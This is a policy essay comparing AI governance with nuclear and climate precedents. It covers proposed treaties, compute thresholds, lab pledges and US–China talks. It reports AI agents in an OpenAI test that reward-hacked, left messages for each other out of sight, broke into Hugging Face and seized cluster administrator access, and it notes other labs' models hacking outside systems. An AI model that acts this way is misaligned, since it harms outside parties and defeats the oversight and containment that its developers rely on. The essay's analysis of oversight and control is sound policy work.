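Legislators still prefer thresholds they can easily check. According to Klonick, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and be able to shut their systems down. It covers companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models trained with at least $100 million of compute. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a developer could match a $100 million training run for about $12.5 million two years later, even if chips became no cheaper. The revenue test would also exclude a developer that gives its models away and earns little from AI.

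A sensible compromise is to use compute to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what developers may do with those models. Responses can also be graded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* proposes a scale of warning levels for loss of control, from normal operation to a fundamental failure of the controls.

Limits on AI would still be awkward to enforce because violations can be small. When a state tests a bomb, everyone knows it has crossed the line. But a developer that exceeds an AI limit by 5% has done something only slightly worse than a rival that complied, so a severe penalty would look disproportionate. If other governments ignore the violation, the next developer may exceed the limit by 10%.

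### Treaties and the pace of AI

Governments took twelve years after Hiroshima to set up the IAEA, and the NPT came into force only in 1970. They adopted the first climate convention in 1992, but the Kyoto Protocol did not take effect until 2005. These delays did less damage than they might have, because the material needed for a bomb hardly changed and the climate responds to emissions over decades.

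AI can change greatly within one round of negotiations. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its games and frontier models scored under 1%. The first perfect score, on an adapted set-up, came eight months later. This exaggerates the general rate of progress, because the designers chose problems that existing models did badly on and developers then had a clear target. But if negotiators drafting a treaty in March had assumed that this kind of reasoning was a distant prospect, they would have been wrong by the end of the year.

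Users switch between models just as quickly. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models. Chinese models went from a small minority of its traffic in February to a majority in September. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but the shift shows how quickly a list of important suppliers could become outdated.

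Diplomats can move fast when they have done the groundwork. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the text of a partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks on a full one. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases it already covers, and the change binds every member without a new round of ratification. An AI agreement could use the same procedure to revise its compute thresholds every few months. But governments would have to accept limits they had not yet seen, on a technology they consider vital to their security.

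National governments can act sooner through powers they already have. According to Klonick, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Such orders are quick partly because they skip the usual procedures, which has raised due process concerns.

Even a national order would have been slow compared with the July incident. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents regained internet access on 8 July and had extensive access to Hugging Face's servers by 12 July. OpenAI's own security alert came a week later. The company now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Any outside inspectorate would have to rely on automatic monitoring and on people already authorised to stop a run, since no international committee could meet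 in time.

### AI that helps to build AI

AI can contribute to the research that produces better AI, whereas nuclear weapons and coal-fired power stations cannot help design their successors. The closest nuclear parallel is the breeder reactor, which makes more plutonium than it consumes, but doubling the stock this way takes a decade or more. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) describes the expected breakthrough as "recursive self-improvement", the point at which AI trains each successive model. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

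AI already writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. That does not make the research as fast as it might sound. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI's share took no time, the project would go at most five times faster, because people would still have to do the remaining 20%. Researchers also wait for experiments to finish, and the largest ones need thousands of chips however quickly someone writes the code.

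Estimates from inside the laboratories warrant some caution. In a 2025 experiment by the evaluation organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to seek evidence beyond staff impressions.

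Whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI doubles training efficiency in eight months, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, it arrives in six months, and the one after that in four and a half. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, would take about 30 months. If each doubling takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the intervals lengthen instead, and ten doublings would take about 22 years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and a shortage of chips could slow progress in either.

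If the fast case is right, a small lead could grow by itself, which would make governments more afraid of coming second. The fast case would also weaken an agreement that capped training but let companies keep running their existing models. Those models could search for more efficient training methods, and the same cap would then allow more capable models every month. Governments would then need to restrict some of the research that models do, which is much harder to inspect than a training run.

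AI can also help the people trying to control it. OpenAI continuously uses models to attack its own defences, and it uses automated monitors to read the reasoning of models in training. Companies can also still slow down. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August.

### A danger to its owner

Nuclear weapons have endangered their owners mainly through accidents and false alarms. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. Conventional explosives in several of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but no bomb produced a nuclear explosion. Engineers can greatly reduce this danger because a bomb does not act on its own. American designers aim for less than a one-in-a-million chance that an accidental detonation at one point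 in the explosives would set off a significant nuclear blast. Climate policy has the same advantage, since power stations do not act to prevent their own closure.

An AI agent can look for ways around the barriers its owner sets up. OpenAI's agents did this during a test of how well its models could exploit flawed software, which the company ran with some safeguards turned off. Agents that could not solve their tasks searched for the answers elsewhere, which led them to Hugging Face. Agents that were supposed to work alone also found a way to leave each other messages and used them to share discoveries and divide up the work. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

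OpenAI traces much of this to "reward hacking", in which a model learns to earn a high score by unintended means. Training had reinforced some of the cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the tests, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Many agents already had the correct answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. Some other agents recognised that the activity was unethical and refused to join in.

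This was far from an AI system trying to seize power, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. But the problem went beyond one laboratory. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that Anthropic then searched its own records and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Google disclosed in September that its models had hacked three companies in May (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*).

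The NPT's division between holders and non-holders is a poor model for guarding against AI failures, because it is based on the assumption that the main risk comes from new holders. With AI, the existing holders train the most capable systems and will probably meet the worst failures first, so inspectors would have to start with them.

Those who hold a dangerous technology have a selfish reason to cooperate on safety. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared the idea of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and each side was safer if the other had them. Rival AI developers could likewise share ways to contain and monitor their models. However, an AI model, unlike a bomb, could learn to bypass its controls. A technique for controlling models may also make them more useful, which would give a company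 a reason to keep it private.

### Waiting for an AI Hiroshima

Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, argued in July 2026 that the world could not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing on rules. Stan (2026), in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, quotes her as saying that nuclear agreements came only after the first bomb had shown what it could do. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, had already argued against the comparison on the grounds that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had demonstrated the nuclear danger, while there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI.

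Röhrlich considers this account of Hiroshima too simple. Many leaders of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA was partly an attempt to win acceptance for nuclear technology and shape the new world order. After Hiroshima, no government could doubt that the bomb worked, but governments still disagreed for years about what to do.

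Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, nevertheless expect that serious cooperation on AI will require a crisis. Their examples include the Chernobyl reactor accident, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. In their case studies, governments responded best when they already had the institutions, experts and monitoring they needed. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance, with agreed red lines and conditions that would trigger emergency powers. Their method is biased because they start from crises and give less attention to agreements that governments reached without one. But preparing would be useful even if they are wrong that cooperation requires a crisis.

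People disagree about whether the 2026 incidents were the demonstration of danger that AI had lacked. OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" for the world. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw it as the first real case of a long-feared loss of control, though the immediate damage was limited. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning.

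Sceptics blame the company more than the technology. Klonick argues that OpenAI used its own carelessness to advertise how powerful its models are. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says the agents were not properly restricted and that journalists accepted the industry's version too readily. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* focuses more on the technology, because the agent went far beyond what researchers intended and showed how hard powerful systems are to contain. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that the company exploited a serious security failure for publicity, but that models do carry out requests in ways nobody wanted.

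The middle view fits the evidence best. OpenAI admits that it reduced the safeguards and that one of its teams noticed warning signs in May. But poor containment explains only how the agents got out. Nobody had told them to attack another company, and they found previously unknown flaws to do it. Klonick fears that a focus on rogue machines will lead Congress to choose kill switches over incident reporting, independent audits and liability for harm. Governments could require all of these without settling whether the model or the company was more at fault.

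The incident still fell far short of Hiroshima. It showed that developers can lose control of their systems, but the claim that AI could kill millions of people remains a forecast. Severity may not determine which incidents get noticed. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists several earlier incidents that drew little reaction, including one in which an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. It suggests that the July incident got more attention partly because a leading laboratory said it mattered. The harm from AI may also never come in a single event. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares it to a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict.

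A demonstration would also have to persuade Beijing, since a mutual pause depends on both governments being worried. Smith thinks neither the sceptics nor China is yet "properly scared". Chinese leaders could easily see July's events as American carelessness. Garton Ash doubts that even an AI Hiroshima would overcome the competition between companies and between the two powers.

The Chernobyl accident may be a better comparison than a bombing. Within five months of it, governments adopted two conventions, one on mutual help in nuclear emergencies and one requiring states to report accidents that could affect their neighbours. Two months after OpenAI's disclosure, Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed a formal dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel is so far an open line between the American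 treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier, with no permanent technical staff.

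## Agreements modelled on each precedent, and what has been accepted

Ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and put the whole technology under an international authority. Researchers have drafted AI agreements nearly as drastic, but governments and companies have accepted much less, mostly talks, voluntary promises and a channel for reporting accidents.

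### The Baruch Plan

The American offer grew out of a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers wrote for the State Department in early 1946. They thought inspections alone would fail because inspectors could only guess what governments meant to do with the uranium mines, enrichment plants and large reactors they owned. The advisers wanted an international authority to own or run the dangerous facilities and spread them among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would reveal its plans at once, and its rivals would have plants on their own territory.

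The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946 and added swift punishment for violators. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban the bomb, destroy existing stocks within three months and work out the controls afterwards. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and abandon its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. It would also have lost its veto in an organisation where Washington could count on most of the votes. Gromyko's plan would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check Soviet compliance.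 In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had been better drafted. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb within weeks of Hiroshima. President Truman privately told Baruch that the United States should keep its atomic weapons until it was sure no other country could arm. American forces tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the UN Atomic Energy Commission was in session.

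In their 2021 study *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe drew lessons from this period. They conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when people think a technology threatens their existence, although some of that support will be shallow or cynical. Technical experts can have great influence if they understand politics. Public opinion may favour cooperation, but it is often poorly informed and easy to manipulate. They also expect secrecy to matter, perhaps for the worse, and find that governments mostly muddled through. One failed plan is weak evidence about whether an AI agreement would succeed, but it does show that a treaty between unequal powers is likely to break down over who gives something up first.

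### Treaties built on chips

In 2023, Altman and his colleagues suggested an IAEA for AI that would inspect large projects, but they did not explain what would happen to a country that refused inspection. Belfield proposes denying such a country chips. Belfield's scheme has four institutions, starting with regulation inside each country. At first, a developer would have to notify its government of a frontier training run. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it would need approval in advance, as some dangerous biological experiments already do.

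Operators of large data centres would also report how they used their chips. To check the reports, an auditor could send cryptographic challenges to chips chosen at random and see which ones failed to answer in time. If 29,000 of a company's 500,000 chips were busy with a secret training run, 50 challenges would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them (1 − 0.942⁵⁰). The auditor would learn only whether a chip was in use, not what it was computing, so the test would be useful only for chips the operator had declared idle.

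An International AI Agency would then monitor these national systems and help share the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA both inspects nuclear facilities and promotes nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would enforce its standards by barring advanced chip exports to any country whose regulation the agency had not certified. Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with private companies. Agreements with adversaries would come only in the last phase of that project.

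Belfield accepts that the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. By 2030, a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents. If better algorithms or training spread across many sites reduced the need for huge data centres, the case for all four institutions would be much weaker. The assumption about compute currently looks sound for the most advanced models but weak for older capabilities that are already dangerous.

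"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, also starts with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely and work together to stop outsiders from undermining either commitment. Their control of the chip supply would let them offer rewards and threaten penalties.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager reached a similar position by comparing ways of governing military technologies. They found only one multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent. They call it NPT+, and it combines nonproliferation with norms on how those who already have a technology may use it. The added norms suit AI because those who already have it are a large part of the danger.

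The strictest design is a draft treaty that Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the usual threshold for extra scrutiny, and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so owners could not quickly break the ban with a cluster small enough to go unregistered.

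More efficient training methods would make even a cap that low less effective over time. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match a present run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four and a half years, or in two years at Epoch AI's rate. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, as does the regime Barnett describes.

| Design | Who joins | What it forbids | What members receive | How it punishes defectors |
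|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All UN members, in principle | National control of dangerous nuclear facilities, and later bombs | Peaceful nuclear technology and an end to the American monopoly | Penalties that no great power can veto |
| IAEA for AI (Altman and colleagues) | Countries with very large AI projects | Uninspected projects above a threshold | Assurance about rivals' projects | Limits on deployment, with no stated answer to a refusal |
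| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Any country with certified regulation | Frontier training outside that regulation | Advanced chips and a share of AI's benefits | No chip imports |
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | The United States and allies first | Unregulated frontier development | Shared benefits of safe AI | Export controls on outsiders |
| NPT+ (Emery-Xu and colleagues) | Present holders and states that abstain | Spread to new holders, and certain uses | Fewer rivals and common rules on use | Pressure from the leading powers, as under the NPT |
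| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China first, then others | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Existing AI, and assurance that rivals have stopped | Sanctions, then sabotage or force as a last resort |

The proposals that begin with American allies have the Baruch Plan's main defect. They would keep the United States ahead while asking China to accept inspections. China already argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports. The MIRI draft is more even-handed because both countries would stop development together, but the freeze would also preserve the American lead in compute.

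Denying chips is a strong penalty for a country that makes none, but a weaker one for China, which has its own producers. It also gives a country little reason to comply unless compliance would end the denial. American controls restrict sales to Chinese companies no matter how carefully China regulates its laboratories, so China cannot earn better access by complying. The NPT at least promised peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb.

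### Panels, pledges and clubs

Climate diplomacy began with an agreed account of the science. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and its first report, in 1990, helped lead to the 1992 climate convention. The UN General Assembly created a similar panel for AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the evidence, without telling governments what to do. Governments can discuss the findings at a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

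The panel is likely to be most useful where governments disagree about the facts. A pause, for example, needs both leading countries to believe the danger is serious. But the panel's remit excludes military AI, and it has no power to inspect laboratories. The United States was one of only two countries that voted against its list of members in February 2026. Even a very good report would do little about free-riding, as the climate panel's record shows.

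At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), voluntarily pledged to publish safety frameworks. Each agreed to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. On paper, this is a stronger promise than most governments made under the Paris Agreement. But each company chooses its own level and largely judges its own compliance, whereas members of the Paris Agreement have to report in a common format to outside experts.

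The United States has also taken the voluntary route. President Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed reporting requirements on developers, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Seventeen months later, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

Nobody has yet formed an AI club with trade penalties, though Trager, Harack and colleagues designed one in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards. Members would refuse imports of goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also withhold chips from those countries. This is close to the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders, but it would be much harder to enforce, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator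 for CFCs but cannot tell which AI model helped design it. Belfield's agreement avoids that difficulty by restricting chips. Although he calls it an NPT for AI, it works more like Nordhaus's climate club, with chip restrictions in place of tariffs.

### The September slowdown

In September 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories said they wanted to go further than they had in Seoul. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that slowing down by even a year or two would let researchers greatly reduce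 that danger.

The essay set out three steps with different conditions:

| Step | Terms | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get continuing, employee-like access, check safety practices and report incidents | None for Anthropic, which committed to it at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Other companies have to join, and some forms need government support |
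| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | Governments have to agree and find ways to verify compliance |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Their commitments were narrower than that suggests. Altman promised to copy the evaluators and welcomed federal safety standards, but said pacing did not mean stopping and progress would remain rapid. The evaluators were the only measure a company could provide without waiting for others.

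The Associated Press story *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarises four kinds of agreement that Amodei described for governments, from easiest to hardest. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Next would come testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The hardest would be a broad slowdown or pause. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why a country might accept a limit that left it secure, but it is less helpful on enforcement. Satellites could count missile silos, but a speed limit would require inspectors to measure how much of a laboratory's research AI was doing by itself.

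Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, also objected that the proposals would let a handful of powerful laboratories in one country set the rules for everyone, with a waiver from competition law. The Soviet Union had made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. Elham Tabassi of Brookings pointed out that until companies make their commitments firm and public, they control how much access their auditors get.

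The White House accord followed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks systems it was not meant to touch.
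2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord says laws might eventually make sense but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. On the same day, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more independent. But Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, which is at least a costly gesture.

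By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed turning the scheme into law. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of self-improvement, and slow the frontier. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wanted the United States to keep its export controls while it negotiated with China. An American government might well accept that combination. But China would have to slow down while remaining behind, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the country that is behind has the strongest reason to keep racing.

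### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials had discussed AI alongside trade by 21 September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that week, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments issued separate statements announcing a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council put it in November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, say the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

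*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who said AI must develop under human control. China does not regard the dialogue as a substitute for wider negotiations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said the UN should be the main channel.

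On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He linked the talks to Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, at a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

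EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the round was still due the day before the summit, but neither government had announced a date. It is unclear whether the round took place on time or produced anything. Even if it went exactly as Bessent planned, it would have produced an exchange of testing methods but no limit on either country's models.

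The incident channel was also unfinished. Neither government had said publicly who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what the other side should do after an alert. These details matter because a warning without context could cause alarm. If China reported that one of its models had escaped and was attacking American servers, American officials would have to decide quickly whether to believe it was an accident.

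Washington and Moscow dealt with a similar problem in stages. They set up a hotline in 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971, they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. They agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, though the earlier communication agreements probably did not cause them. AI diplomats may not have nine years to repeat this sequence, because at the historical rate, algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed for a given ability more than 10,000-fold in that time.

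### The joint experts' proposal

In September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations for what the American and Chinese governments might agree on next. Both had taken part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or most important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

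The proposal borrows from nuclear crisis management and would not limit who can build advanced AI or how much compute they use, which makes it easier to accept. Neither the United States nor China would gain much by letting software start a nuclear war, and Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Verification would be difficult because an outsider cannot see whether a person or a program authorised an attack, but each government has its own reasons to keep people in charge.

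The hotline may be the weakest part. Carla Freeman, a China specialist cited by AsiaOne, recalls that Chinese officials did not answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak before the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only four days. A hotline would work better if both leaders approved some messages in advance, such as a notice that an incident was unauthorised and under investigation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

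### How the predictions have done

Talks commit governments only to keep meeting. Notification commits them to share certain facts, and a binding limit makes some conduct illegal. Sorting the main measures this way shows how little anyone has given up:

| Measure | Who accepted it | What it amounts to | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Most UN members | Scientific advice and talks | None |
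| Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies at first | Voluntary pledges | Bad publicity |
| American pre-release review | Developers that volunteer | Voluntary testing | None |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Voluntary controls and audits | Bad publicity |
| US–China dialogue | Both governments | Talks | None |
| US–China incident channel | Both governments | Notification, with no published threshold | None announced |
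| EU AI Act | EU members | Binding duties for the largest models, with no cap on training | Fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover |
| American chip controls | The United States alone | Binding limits on sales | Fines and prison |

The climate precedent suggests that AI agreements will be broad but contain little, and most of those in the table fit. Even the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI, sets general principles on human rights and democracy and exempts national security. But the precedent also suggests that nearly every country will join, and the United States has opposed even a panel that only writes reports. Free-riding does not explain this opposition well, because membership would have required almost nothing of the United States. Trump says he resists new guardrails to preserve American leadership, which has more to do with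 rivalry.

If AI governance followed the nuclear precedent, a few powers would use a scarce input to set terms for everyone else. Chip controls are the only measure in the table that works this way, and they have real force. But they are US restrictions on a rival, China. The United States has not asked China to accept safeguards in exchange for chips, and neither country has accepted a binding international limit on its own training runs.

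The record is also short, since governments held their first summit on AI safety in November 2023. Three years after Hiroshima, nuclear diplomacy had produced only the failed Baruch Plan. The IAEA, the test bans and the NPT all came later. The lack of a binding AI treaty is therefore weak evidence that governments will never agree on one, but stronger evidence that they will not agree as fast as the technology develops unless their priorities change.

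### Whether to wait for a crisis

Chatham House, the London institute that published Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues' study, expects a crisis to bring that change, and thinks durable rules may have to wait for one. The Baruch Plan gives reason to doubt that a crisis would be enough. Hiroshima made the danger of nuclear weapons clear, and the United States proposed international control within a year, but the bombing also persuaded Stalin that he needed a bomb as fast as possible. A disaster involving AI could likewise convince a government that the technology was too powerful to leave to its rivals.

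Some crises would also be hard to recover from. A government can shut down a damaged reactor, but it could not recall a dangerous open-weight model once it had spread. If a developer lost control of a much more capable system, governments might have no chance to negotiate afterwards.

Governments have occasionally agreed on limits before anything went wrong. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before any country had put one there, and the 1959 Antarctic Treaty kept military bases off the continent. These limits were fairly easy to accept, because orbiting bombs had few advantages over missiles and no country had much need for a military base in Antarctica. Limits on frontier AI would require governments to give up far more, so Chatham House may be right about those. The same reasoning suggests that governments could agree now on measures that require little sacrifice.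 Washington and Beijing could name the staff for their incident channel and write down what they have to report without slowing any training runs.
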